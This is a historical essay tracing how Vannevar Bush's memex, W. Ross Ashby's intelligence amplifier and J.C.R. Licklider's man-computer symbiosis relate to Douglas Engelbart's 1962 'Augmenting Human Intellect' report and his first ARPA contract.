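# Where Douglas Engelbart's program came from: Vannevar Bush, W. Ross Ashby and J.C.R. Licklider

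## Bush's memex and Engelbart's program, 1945 to 1962

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer who spent most of his career trying to make people better at solving complex problems. He proposed to do this by giving them computers along with new methods of working. He is best known for a 1968 demonstration in which he and his team at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California showed interactive, hyperlinked and networked computing. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, that work followed principles he had set down in an October 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*.

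Three earlier publications may have been sources for Engelbart's 1962 report: the American engineer Vannevar Bush's magazine essay "As We May Think" (1945), the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's proposal for an "intelligence amplifier" (1956), and the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider's paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). Engelbart cited all three. The citations show that he knew these works by 1962, but not that he got his ideas from them. Judging by dates, Bush's essay is the strongest candidate, since Engelbart first read it at the age of twenty, seventeen years before his report came out.

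### The goal of 1951 and the move to SRI

Engelbart grew up on a small farmstead near Portland, Oregon, during the Great Depression. His daughter Christina Engelbart recounts in *A Lifetime Pursuit* that he studied electrical engineering at Oregon State, enlisted in the Navy in 1944 and served in the Philippines as a radar technician. After the war he finished his degree and went to work for the NACA, the government's aeronautical research agency, at Moffett Field in California.

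He stayed until 1951, when he "got fed up with my goalless role", as he wrote in his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (1962). He then set the goal that his later program pursued, which was to increase the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being. He spent years in graduate school at Berkeley and taught there for a while. In the spring of 1957 he was still building prototype gas-discharge devices at his own small company, Digital Techniques, as he told the Stanford Oral History Project in *Douglas Engelbart* (1987). He chose SRI because he thought he could develop his program there. By his account, almost everyone he had told about it until then had reacted badly, and for several years people at SRI did too. The reception improved around 1960, and from March 1961 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped SRI pay for the study that became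 the report.

### Augmentation and the brick pencil

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and find solutions. A person might understand a problem faster, solve one that had seemed insoluble, or gain a useful understanding of a situation that had been too complex to grasp. Engelbart had in mind the problems of diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, whether those problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years.

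In his view everyone already lives with a great deal of augmentation. Nobody organizes a committee or designs a building with bare senses, muscles and brain. Culture supplies the rest, and Engelbart sorts what it supplies, the "augmentation means", into four classes:

- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols he attaches to them.
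- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which he organizes work toward a goal.
- Training is the conditioning that makes him able to use the other three.

Engelbart therefore proposed to improve the whole combination, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. He called it the H-LAM/T system.

Engelbart insisted on considering the system as a whole because a change in one part spreads to the others. One of his examples is an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any line of text the writer passes it over. The device saves some retyping. It also makes rearranging a draft very easy, so the writer can begin by writing down thoughts in any order, keep more elaborate files, and adopt methods of work that depend on those files.

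To show the same dependence in reverse, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and copying a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. He then asked how a civilization with brains as good as ours would have developed if it had never had a lighter pencil. Commerce and government would have kept different records. Fewer people would have attempted calculations and long written arguments because of the effort involved, and the symbols would probably have evolved to need less movement.

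He offered this in support of what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart's version adds that how people handle symbols outside their heads affects both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. The brick is weak evidence for such a large claim. The trial shows that a heavy pencil slows writing, but the claims about civilization are conjecture, and Engelbart himself said the trial gave them only slight intuitive support. The idea gave him a direction for research, because if pencils had shaped thinking, a computer that stored, recalled and rearranged symbols before a person's eyes might shape it again.

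### A record too large to consult

Bush had taken up a related problem, the difficulty of finding and using what other researchers had published. During the war he directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated some six thousand American scientists. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) proposed that when the war ended these scientists, especially the physicists, should work on making the store of human knowledge usable. Researchers were publishing far more than anyone could read, and they searched it with methods he dated to "the days of square-rigged ships". Mendel's laws of genetics had been lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people who could have extended it, and Bush thought similar losses were happening all the time.

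Storage worried Bush much less. If microfilm could shrink each page a hundredfold in height and in width, the bulk of a library would fall by a factor of 10,000, and a million volumes would fit into one end of a desk. Someone would still have to find the right page, but machines could already do this in simple cases. A card sorter could go through a factory's employee cards and pick out everyone who lived in Trenton and knew Spanish. A telephone exchange did better, because each digit dialed narrowed the search, so the equipment never had to check every line.

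Bush thought the deeper problem was indexing itself. An item filed by letter or number sits in one place unless somebody makes duplicates. The searcher has to know the rules that lead there, and after finding one item must leave the system and start again on a new path to reach the next. Bush contrasted this with human memory, which "operates by association", with one item suggesting another. He did not expect a machine to match the mind's speed or flexibility in following associations, but he thought it could preserve them better, since unused trails in memory fade.

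The memex was his picture of such a machine. It is a desk with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, buttons and levers, and a store of microfilm inside. The owner buys most of the contents ready-made and photographs his own notes and letters onto blank film. He can still call up a book by its code in the ordinary way. The essential feature is the joining of two items, which goes like this:

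1. The user names a new trail, writes the name into a code book and taps it out on the keyboard.
2. He has the two items before him, side by side. Each has blank code spaces along the bottom, and a pointer marks one space on each.
3. He taps a single key. The code word appears in both spaces, and the machine adds a pattern of dots, out of view, that gives the index number of the other item.
4. From then on, whenever one of the items is on the screen, a button below the code space brings up the other. A photocell picks up the dots and so supplies the number.

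The user builds an associative trail by joining more items, then moves along it with a lever, like turning the pages of a book. An item can belong to many trails, which addresses Bush's complaint that filing systems keep each item in only one place.

In Bush's example, a man wants to know why the short Turkish bow seems to have been better than the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, then something pertinent in a history, and ties the two together. He keeps adding items to this trail, sometimes with a comment. When he finds that the elasticity of the available materials mattered a great deal, he starts a side trail through textbooks and tables of physical constants and adds a page of his own analysis in longhand. Several years later, while talking with a friend about the way peoples resist useful innovations, he remembers that the Europeans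 never adopted the Turkish bow. He looks up the trail in his code book and runs through it. Then he has the machine photograph the whole trail and gives the copy to his friend, who inserts it in his own memex and links it to a more general trail there. The friend can thus use research on archery for a question about innovation. Bush expected that some people, whom he called "trail blazers", would make a profession of establishing useful paths through the common record.

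Nobody ever built a memex. *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Barnet, 2008) traces its parts to machines Bush had worked on in the 1930s, among them the Comparator, a code-breaking device for the Navy. Bush reused the Comparator's photoelectric components and optical reader in his design for the memex. He also still believed in microfilm, although the film in the Comparator had been so fragile that his team replaced it with paper tape. His 1945 essay gave readers a description of how someone might work with a memex, but left the engineering largely open.

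### Engelbart's testimony

Engelbart read Bush's essay in *Life* magazine, which had reprinted it for a much larger public. A caption in that version said the memex "would file material by association". According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium*, he read it in September 1945, shortly after arriving in the Philippines, in a Red Cross library in a hut on stilts on the island of Leyte. Many years later he said that it "just thrilled the hell out of me", as quoted in *Engelbart pages* (2013). The same source is slightly inconsistent about why he was there. It says he was waiting for a ship home, but in his own words the Navy had left him on an island to await his next assignment.

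A better source is the letter Engelbart sent to Bush on 24 May 1962, before he had a laboratory or a reputation, to ask for permission to quote the essay at length. He wrote that the essay "has probably influenced me quite basically", and recalled "avidly reading it" on Leyte in the fall of 1945. He had come across it again about three years before the letter, around 1959, and was "rather startled to realize how much I had aligned my sights" with what Bush had described. He added that he would not be surprised if that first reading had influenced the course of his thoughts and actions.

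This account is early and first-hand, and there is no reason to think it insincere, but it is an inference. Engelbart reports no memory of thinking about the memex when he chose his goal in 1951. He notices a resemblance, remembers having read the essay, and concludes that the essay probably explains the resemblance. He was also asking a famous man for a favor, and people tend to give credit generously when they do that.

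His surprise in 1959 suggests that he had not spent the 1950s consciously working from Bush's idea. The Computer History Museum comes close to saying that he had. In its account, Engelbart wondered whether the new digital computer, in place of microfilm, could be the heart of a system like the one he had read about, and then decided to make this his life's work. That is hard to reconcile with the letter. The essay may instead have kept influencing him after he had stopped thinking about it, or he may have reached similar aims by himself and then found that Bush had been there first. Both readings fit the letter better, but it doesn't show which is right, and Engelbart's "probably" suggests that he didn't know either.

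According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the essay did not appear in Engelbart's work until about 1959 or 1960, when he found a copy to study and made notes in its margins. The program summary he enclosed with the letter lists Bush first among the researchers who had seen what close cooperation with information machines could offer. But the list is in date order, so Bush's position on it doesn't show how much he influenced Engelbart.

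A filing system that Engelbart describes in the 1962 report is more telling. He says he had used it for eight years, so from about 1954, well before he rediscovered Bush. He wrote single thoughts and facts on small cards and notched their edges to stand for subject headings. A needle pushed through the deck then separated the cards on any chosen subject. Because one card could carry many notches, the system already avoided Bush's first objection to indexing, that an item can be in only one place. It did not address his second, since it had no convenient way to link a card to the next in a train of thought, and Engelbart found that he often wanted one. This suggests that he felt the need in his own practice and then recognized Bush's trails as an answer to it. The evidence is weak, however, because hand-notched cards could hardly have supported trails even if he had had them in mind from the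 start.

Later writers have been more certain of Bush's influence. The *Bush Symposium* article in ACM *Interactions*, on a conference held for the essay's fiftieth anniversary, credits Bush with creating the future through his influence on Engelbart and others. Barnet cites a study by Linda C. Smith of how later authors cited the essay, which found that they all believed modern hypertext goes back to it. Their agreement is evidence of what the field came to believe about its origins. The evidence for what Engelbart owed to Bush before 1959 is his own guess and a plausible story. The debt is documented only from 1959 on, mostly in the report.

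### What he took and what he changed

In the 1962 report, Engelbart summarizes the first part of Bush's essay and quotes everything from the introduction of the memex to the end. He then puts Bush's idea into his own terms, treating the trail as a new way of structuring symbols that an artifact makes practical. He observes that anyone with ordinary photographic equipment and filing cabinets could have built a trail in 1945, but fetching and copying would have taken so long that their memory and patience would have given out, so nobody would have tried. A machine that does this work quickly makes the method routine. This is the reverse of his brick-pencil example, in which a clumsier tool makes a familiar method impractical.

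Engelbart also noted that the memex user in Bush's essay gives a friend a copy of his trail on the bow. He thought this showed how tools for individuals could change the way people cooperate intellectually, and he considered such changes a very significant part of the research's value.

Engelbart first used the idea to work out how a machine might add trails to his notched cards. To link card A to card B, the user would put B in a slot where the machine could sense its serial number, and the machine would punch that number into a reserved zone on A. To follow the link later, the user would place A under a sensing head, which would set the sorter to pull out B. Engelbart guessed that making a link would take about three seconds and following one would take three to five. His link ran only from A to B, whereas in Bush's memex each linked item carried the other's number, so the link ran both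 ways.

The direction of links became important in the fictional demonstration that fills much of the report, in which an experienced user named Joe shows a visitor a computer system of the future. Joe links single statements, and even words within a sentence, whereas Bush joined whole documents or pages. Joe's links come in different types, and most have a direction. An "antecedent" link runs from a statement to the statements on which it rests, so Joe can see only the grounds for a claim. He can also follow the same links backwards to see what depends on it. The computer can draw the entire argument as a network of dots and lines. After this display, Joe calls Bush's associative trails "a primitive example" of what the system can do.

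By then computer scientists had something similar working. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote early artificial intelligence programs to simulate human thought, organized their data in lists. Each element of a list contains the information needed to locate the next one, and Engelbart remarks that Bush had proposed exactly this way of linking for his trails. An element could also be a list itself, which allowed structures of any depth. Engelbart does not suggest that the three took the idea from Bush. He expected their techniques to be of considerable value for building augmentation systems.

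Engelbart's largest change to the memex concerned the microfilm. In a memex, the photocell detects the code dots, but the page beside them is only a picture, which the machine can fetch but not process. Engelbart wanted a computer to store the whole structure of concepts a person was working with, in a form that might be unreadable to people, and to compose whatever view of it the person needed at the time. For example, it could gather every statement bearing on one consideration, or replace an author's special terms with the reader's own definitions. To do this, the computer would have to be able to read everything in the store. Engelbart therefore conjectured that reference information would be much more valuable in computer-readable form, and that storage systems based on tiny photographic images, the medium Bush had chosen for the memex, would be considerably less valuable than people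 generally assumed.

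## Ashby's intelligence amplifier and Engelbart's new meaning for it, 1956 to 1962

The memex retrieved pages, and its owner decided what to make of them. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was interested in machines that could take over some of the deciding. He was a psychiatrist and the director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, England. He also wrote about cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby explained that his purpose throughout was to learn how to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". The book's last two chapters, which he called somewhat speculative, lead up to the claim that people can amplify intelligence, much as they already amplify physical power.

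### How a regulator can outdo its maker

Ashby used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps a system in an acceptable state despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a psychotherapist. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances, which limits what it can achieve. An economist who cannot match everything that might upset an economy has to choose which disturbances to control and which to tolerate.

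Ashby thought that human beings, despite their limited capacity, could build a regulator better able than they are to cure the ills of society. One regulator can build another, and the second may have a larger capacity than the first.

Ashby treated making a machine as a kind of selection. A designer picks out one machine from all those that might have resulted, and Ashby measured the selection in bits, or yes-or-no choices. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits, so someone who has made a two-bit selection and then a three-bit one still needs another 0.7. The total can't be reduced, but it can come from more than one selector, which Ashby called supplementation. A husband might rule out every car that costs £1,000 or more and leave the rest of the choice to his wife, who might narrow it to two models and toss a coin.

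A crane works the same way. Its driver cannot create energy. He moves a switch, and coal or oil supplies almost all the energy that lifts the load. Ashby compared him to a boy who manages heavy loads only because his father picks them up. A crane's designer has to remember that the machine does not amplify power, since at least as much goes in as comes out. To someone running a dock, the amplification is real because the ships get loaded sooner. Ashby thought both views were right, and that the same was true of amplified regulation.

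Ashby illustrates this with a thermostat. Suppose a water bath drifts from the right temperature 100 times a day, and each time somebody must choose between warming it and cooling it. Each choice is one bit of selection, which adds up to 36,500 bits a year. Suppose also that making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection. The owner makes that selection once, and the thermostat then makes the 36,500 bits of selection for the year. The gain over the year is 36,500 ÷ 1,000, or about 36 times.

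The extra selection comes mostly from the bath. The thermostat responds directly to the temperature, so the information no longer has to pass through the owner. Ashby made this point about a larger case. Twenty men cannot adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to maintain air conditioners that do.

The 1,000 bits are an assumption, and the gain depends on repetition. Over five days the bath would need only 500 bits of correction, so building the thermostat would take more bits than it saved. Ashby accepted that amplification doesn't always occur, but he thought nature had relied on it for a long time. Genes cannot specify a response to everything an animal will meet, so in mammals they specify a brain that learns many of its responses from the environment.

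### Finding one atom in the universe

Even if a machine could make a very large selection, it might take far too long. Ashby answered with the example of searching the visible universe for one particular atom among about 10^73. Testing a million atoms a second, a machine would need more than 10^57 centuries to test them all. The alternative is to divide the universe in two, ask which half contains the atom, divide that half in two, and so on. Since 2^243 is slightly more than 10^73, 243 answers are enough, and at one answer a second the search takes just over four minutes.

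Ashby's example shows how few answers a searcher would need, but he added "assuming it possible", which is a large assumption. The searcher needs a way to tell which half the atom is in without examining the atoms one by one, and Ashby didn't suggest one.

Ashby said that a search of this kind is practical when the parts of a system are independent. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, has about 10^70 combinations, far too many to try. But if the machine consists of 50 independent parts, each with its own input, someone can set the parts one at a time in at most 1,250 trials. This doesn't work if every input affects every part. Ashby thought that the world mostly consists of independent parts. For example, turning a page doesn't change the lights or make the clock run faster.

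That is true of pages, but Ashby's first chapter makes it harder to believe of the systems he most wanted to regulate. He describes systems there that are so interconnected that changing one factor immediately changes others, so they cannot be studied one factor at a time. His outstanding examples of complexity include the brain and the human economy.

### From selection to intelligence

Ashby turns to intelligence only in the last page or so of the book. He observes that solving almost any puzzle means selecting one item from a set, such as the number of apples in John's sack or the letters that fit a row of blank spaces. Intelligence tests mostly measure the same ability. A child asked how to find a ball in a field, for example, must choose one of the few suitable paths from all the possible ones. Ashby thinks that if a sealed box kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, we could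 hardly deny that its behavior was equivalent to high intelligence. So intellectual power may simply be the power of appropriate selection, and since people can amplify selection, it seems to follow that they can amplify intellectual power.

The argument works best for puzzles, which come with a set of possible answers and a way to check them, while a scientist looking for a new theory has no such set. Ashby was aware of this difficulty. According to the index of *Volume 19 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1954), he wrote in 1955 that solving a problem is "finding an element in a set", and in 1956 that selection by halving cannot be quick "in a class that is undefined".

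In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a separate paper of 1956, Ashby gave one possible reply, that a machine can generate the options as it goes along. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news item about that paper, quotes his remark that a random sequence, "if long enough, will contain all the answers". It will also contain all the wrong answers, so the method depends almost entirely on the test used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

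In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff makes this test part of the definition. One part of the amplifier proposes courses of action, and another accepts or rejects them by an outside criterion until one meets it. The designer doesn't need to know all the options. In Krippendorff's example, a chess computer can play no better than its programmer if the programmer lists the good moves. But it can overtake the programmer if it works out more alternatives than the programmer could and makes better use of past successes and failures.

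Chess also has rules that settle who has won. Ashby knew that other cases are less simple. In his book's example, one success and two failures is a good result for a man with three lottery tickets but a bad one for a man tried three times for murder. Somebody has to decide how to combine the separate outcomes, which is easy for a water bath but is a large part of what people in a society disagree about.

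Ashby's argument therefore supports the claim that a machine can beat its designer at picking answers when the designer can say how to recognize a right one and there is a workable way to generate or divide the options. It is not a proof about intelligence in general. Ashby set a similar limit in *What is an intelligent machine?* (reposted in 2018), where he said that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

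### A joke that Engelbart came to accept

During the study that led to the 1962 report, people joked several times that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". He rejected the term at first because he thought the only hope was to match the intelligence people already had more closely to their problems. He also doubted that intelligence was what limited them.

Engelbart changed his mind after asking where the intelligence in a computer system is. A programmer can break an impressive program down into statements in a language such as ALGOL, and those into basic machine commands. Engineers can continue through the arithmetic unit and the logic circuits to transistors and resistors. No layer contains a part that supplies the intelligence. Engelbart concluded that it depends on organization, and borrowed the word "synergism" from biology for parts that achieve more together than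 separately. He called synergism the most likely source of intelligence, and thought that human intelligence must arise from nerve cells in the same way.

Engelbart came to accept the term "intelligence amplifier," which had been suggested as a joke, by giving it a new meaning. Amplifying intelligence would organize a person's existing abilities into higher levels of structure, without raising native intelligence. The amplified intelligence would belong to the whole H-LAM/T system, meaning the person together with language, artifacts, methods and training. Writing an important memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the subject, composing the text, producing copies and distributing them. Engelbart counted using these abilities in the right order as an ability in itself. A better tool or method for any step may allow a better arrangement of the whole process. In this sense, he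 wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries.

Synergism is more a label than an explanation, because a designer can't use it to work out which arrangements will help. Engelbart seems to have known this, since he adopted the word tentatively and wrote that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of the whole system, so researchers would have to experiment. He had no measure comparable to the gain of 36 that Ashby could calculate for his thermostat.

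The two ideas still overlap. Engelbart imagined an architect whose computer works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In Ashby's terms this is supplementation, since the machine adds its calculations to the architect's design. Both men also compared their amplifiers to what evolution did in producing the brain.

Ashby and Engelbart differed over what to build. Ashby asked whether people might use their present powers to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could treat the ills of society. His examples suggest that, like the air conditioners, it would respond to the world directly, without its makers handling each disturbance. Engelbart also worried about society's problems, which he thought were growing in complexity faster than its population or output. He proposed giving the people working on those problems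 minute-to-minute help from a computer.

### How deep the debt goes

Engelbart credits Ashby with the term and cites two works for it, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" and the book *Design for a Brain*. He does not cite *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, so there is no evidence that he knew Ashby's examples of the crane or the thermostat. He writes that the term "is attributed originally to" Ashby, so he may have heard the phrase before he read Ashby.

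The program description that Engelbart sent to Bush in May 1962 has sixteen endnotes, none of which mentions Ashby. The text does not mention amplifying intelligence or synergism either. Engelbart may have taken up both ideas between May and October, or he may have left them out because the description was short and general.

Missing citations are weak evidence, because Engelbart admitted that his were incomplete. He had found too much literature to sort through without a framework, and had then built one from "smatterings picked up in many places". He felt "rather unscholarly" about not supporting it with more references, but said this had been too difficult because he would often have had to explain that he was reading an author in an unusual way, or clear the author of blame for Engelbart's conclusions.

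His discussion of language shows how an influence could go uncredited. Alongside Whorf he cites Alfred Korzybski, the author of *Science and Sanity* (1933), for the view that people find it hard to learn about things for which they have no words. He then considers the objection that a language will change if people often need to express something difficult. In reply he points to recent studies of "self-organizing" systems, in which subtle relationships among the parts can affect how the whole develops, but he names no one. Ashby had published on such systems in 1947, and *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an annotated reading list, describes that work as the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. Engelbart may have had Ashby in mind, or any of the others who had taken up the subject by then.

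He was more specific about work on people and computers cooperating in real time. Besides Bush and Licklider, he names four authors of proposals:

- Stanislaw Ulam recommended close cooperation between mathematicians and computers, in a chapter called "synergesis".
- I. J. Good speculated about computer aid to the intellect and about storing ideas in a network.
- Simon Ramo gave talks and wrote articles on "extending man's intellect", though Engelbart thought he was more concerned with large groups than with individuals.
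- Louis Fein coined "synnoetics" for the cooperation of people, machines and other organisms in a system with more mental power than its components.

Ashby is not on this list. Fein's definition, from an unpublished paper of December 1960, is much closer to Engelbart's meaning of intelligence amplification than anything in Ashby's book, and Ulam's chapter title is close to "synergism". Engelbart doesn't say that he took the idea from either of them, but if he got the new meaning from someone else, Fein and Ulam are more likely sources than Ashby. The only thing he demonstrably took from Ashby was a phrase, which he first resisted and then used to explain a different idea.

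Asaro (2008) writes about Ashby's philosophy in *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers*. Peter Skagestad wrote in 1993 that the pioneers of personal computing theorized about "the essence of human thinking", rather than the essence of the computer, and then looked for ways to make computers improve human thinking (quoted in Lyons, 2018, *intelligence augmentation meeting vannevar and douglas*). This fits Engelbart's aims well but his route to synergism less well, since he got there by taking a computer apart, layer by layer, and only then turned to the human brain.

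## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis and ARPA's money, 1960 to 1977

J.C.R. Licklider (1915–1990) gave Engelbart money, which neither Bush nor Ashby did. He was a psychologist who studied hearing, first at Harvard and then at MIT. In the early 1950s he joined MIT's research on air defense, where engineers were connecting radar to computers and needed to know how to present the results to the people on duty. In 1957 he moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm that bought a digital computer at his urging. He told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that he was then one of very few people who spent four or five hours a day at a computer console, and that he came away "a true believer".

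### The case for symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his central term from biology. The fig tree depends for pollination on an insect whose larvae live and feed inside the fig. Licklider wanted an equally close partnership between people and computers, at least for the years before machines could do most thinking alone. He said none existed yet. In older machinery, the operator did all the directing, and the machine only extended the arm or the eye. In newer automated systems, the operators mostly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate.

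Licklider's first aim was to bring computers into the formulation of problems. A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, and if something unforeseen came up, the work stopped until somebody extended the program. This mattered little if a person could think the problem through beforehand. But Licklider thought that many problems would be easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning, and that some could not be formulated without a computer's help.

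The second aim was cooperation in real time. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computing service of the time. The commander would formulate the problem one day and see a programmer the next. The following week, the computer would spend five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds on the calculation. The battle would be long over before the commander received the result, a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to explore by simulation.

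Licklider used his own work as evidence that such help was worth having. He could find no time-and-motion study of scientific or technical work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours. Keeping records soon became his main activity, and he had to scale the plan back. He still concluded that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their data to a common form, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds.

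This is thin evidence, because the study's only subject was Licklider himself, who also decided what counted as thinking. He admitted the sample was inadequate and said he hoped his own case wasn't typical. Even if the figure is right, it gives only an upper limit on what a computer could save. If a machine took over all the preparation, the remaining 15 percent would still take as long as before, so the work would go at most 6.7 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because some preparation, such as deciding how to make two measurements comparable, takes judgment.

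Licklider also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. This observation doesn't depend on the percentage. Engelbart made the same point two years later with his example of a pencil attached to a brick.

Licklider proposed dividing the work between people and computers according to what each did well. People are flexible and can do many things in parallel, but they are slow and make errors. Computers were fast and accurate but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time. People would therefore set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very improbable situations, which together are too numerous to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine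 work between decisions. It could also recognize patterns and judge relevance, though Licklider expected it to be clearly weaker than people at those tasks. He thought the two contributions would often blend, for instance when a computer suggested a course of action that its user already favored by intuition.

### What stood in the way

None of this was possible with the equipment of 1960. Licklider listed what was missing:

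- **Time-sharing.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought, so it would have to divide its time among many users. Within 10 or 15 years he expected "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, and communication lines that joined the centers into a network.
- **Memory.** Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at current prices, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed to store mainly the numerical data and the references and to leave the rest in books. He also wanted faster ways of finding things than searching item by item. One was the "trie" memory of his colleague Edward Fredkin, in which each letter of a word leads to the address of the next, so all words beginning with "man" share their first three steps.
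- **Language.** People usually tell one another what to achieve, whereas programmers had to tell computers each step to take. Licklider saw two remedies. Programs might learn to find their own steps toward a goal, or users might call up ready-made routines by name and string them together like words. He thought the second was simpler and that researchers had neglected it.
- **Displays and controls.** Most computers offered their users nothing better than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which person and computer could both write and draw, with the computer turning rough sketches into neat ones.

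On memory he was more cautious than Engelbart, who wanted the computer to be able to read everything a person worked with.

### Confirmation for a program already under way

In his 1962 report, Engelbart wrote that Licklider had made "the most general clear case for the modern computer". This praise doesn't mean that Licklider's paper gave Engelbart his own idea, and the dates make that unlikely, since Engelbart had chosen his goal nine years before the paper came out. In "The Augmented Knowledge Workshop", a 1986 talk, he recalled that in 1951 he had already pictured himself at a large display console, with other people at consoles attached to the same computer. He based the picture on the radar screens he had serviced in the Navy. He gave this account 35 years afterward, and later events may have sharpened his memory.

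Licklider seems to have reached his view separately. Kita (2003), *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, describes a 1957 typescript among Licklider's papers, "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". SAGE was the computer network the Air Force was building to coordinate its air defenses, and Kita regards Licklider's network of thinking centers as a transformation of it. So both men had seen military radar displays and wanted to use something like them for thinking.

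Engelbart named a report by Kennedy and Putt of the RAND Corporation, rather than Licklider's paper, as the work that changed how he went about his research. Kennedy and Putt argued that specialists will judge a new kind of research by the standards of their own fields, so its founder should first construct a conceptual framework for it. Engelbart had faced this problem himself. He recalled that an information-retrieval researcher got angry when Engelbart would not agree that his project was simply information retrieval. His 1962 report was his attempt at such a framework. Licklider's paper gave him a published argument by an established scientist that close work with computers deserved serious effort.

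The two programs also differed in how much they expected the person to change. Licklider divided tasks between person and computer, taking both largely as they were. Engelbart wanted to redesign the language, methods and training of the H-LAM/T system together with its machines. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, he regarded this human side as the harder part, because people resist changing it and it holds back everything else.

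Licklider and Engelbart differed in how much they expected users to learn. Licklider thought that one could hardly take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing, and saw this as a reason to develop speech recognition. Engelbart's group built a small five-finger keyset, on which users typed a character by pressing several keys at once, and expected people to learn the code. Engelbart's young children learned it in less than a week. In his talk, he compared easy-to-learn systems to tricycles and asked how much a few hours of learning to balance were worth to someone who wanted to travel farther.

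Licklider and Engelbart differed in emphasis. Licklider later told Aspray and Norberg that he had spent more effort than most colleagues on the skills an operator needed and could develop, and that he wanted systems that would improve their users as well as their programs. But his 1960 paper contains no plan for improving users, which was Engelbart's main task.

### The first ARPA contract

In 1961 the Defense Department assigned its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to improve command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and direct forces. Licklider arrived in October 1962 to run the work, in what became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). He had a secretary and a budget he remembered as about $14 million. Either $7 million or $9 million of that, he wasn't sure which, was already committed to one contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC)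 in Santa Monica.

According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart had written a proposal for two years of funding by 1 March 1962, and he finished his report in the month Licklider started at ARPA. He had met Licklider before, and said that he was figuratively "standing at the door" with both documents. He didn't see how Licklider could consistently refuse him while publicly advocating symbiosis.

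Other funders had turned Engelbart down. One agency sent experts to visit him, then refused because Palo Alto was too far from the centers of computing to attract good programmers. Christina Engelbart writes that some of Licklider's colleagues had the same misgivings, and that he funded the work anyway. That decision is Engelbart's clearest debt to Licklider, who recognized the value of a proposal that fitted no existing field, and who had the authority to pay for it.

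The first contract began in early 1963. Twenty-four years later, Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project from memory that it was for "a couple of hundred thousand dollars". He had proposed to buy a local computer and build an interactive workstation around it, but Licklider made the contract conditional on his writing programs instead for SDC's AN/FSQ-32, a huge military computer about 300 miles away that SDC was to convert to time-sharing.

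Licklider had several reasons for this. He hated to see SDC use the machine for batch processing, in which users hand in jobs and collect the results later. He also believed that research on interaction needed time-sharing systems first. Kita found that eight of the first nine organizations IPTO funded in 1963 had some connection with time-sharing, and she attributes this to his hope for a network of thinking centers. Money may have mattered too. Licklider thought a laboratory needed at least about $300,000 to do anything useful, because it had to have a computer and people to run it. If Engelbart remembered the sum correctly, his contract was below that minimum, and sharing SDC's computer would have been one way to make up the difference.

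The arrangement worked badly. The time-sharing system didn't exist when the contract began. *A General-Purpose Time-Sharing System* (Schwartz, Coffman and Weissman, 1964) dates its operation from June 1963. As Engelbart remembered it, even then the system ran for only a couple of hours a day and crashed repeatedly. His programmer had to write code at SRI in Menlo Park and travel to Santa Monica to test it on a tiny display. Later in 1963 ARPA and SRI changed the plan. SRI bought a small CDC 160A computer for more than $100,000 and connected it to Santa Monica by telephone line. The group did get an experimental system running on the big machine, but Engelbart called the first year "very unproductive" for his purposes. Christina Engelbart says the same of the first two years.

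Kita blames Licklider's condition for slowing the research, and it surely did. Engelbart planned for his group to use its own tools every day and improve them as it went, a method he called bootstrapping. The group could not do that with a computer that was in another city and usually unavailable.

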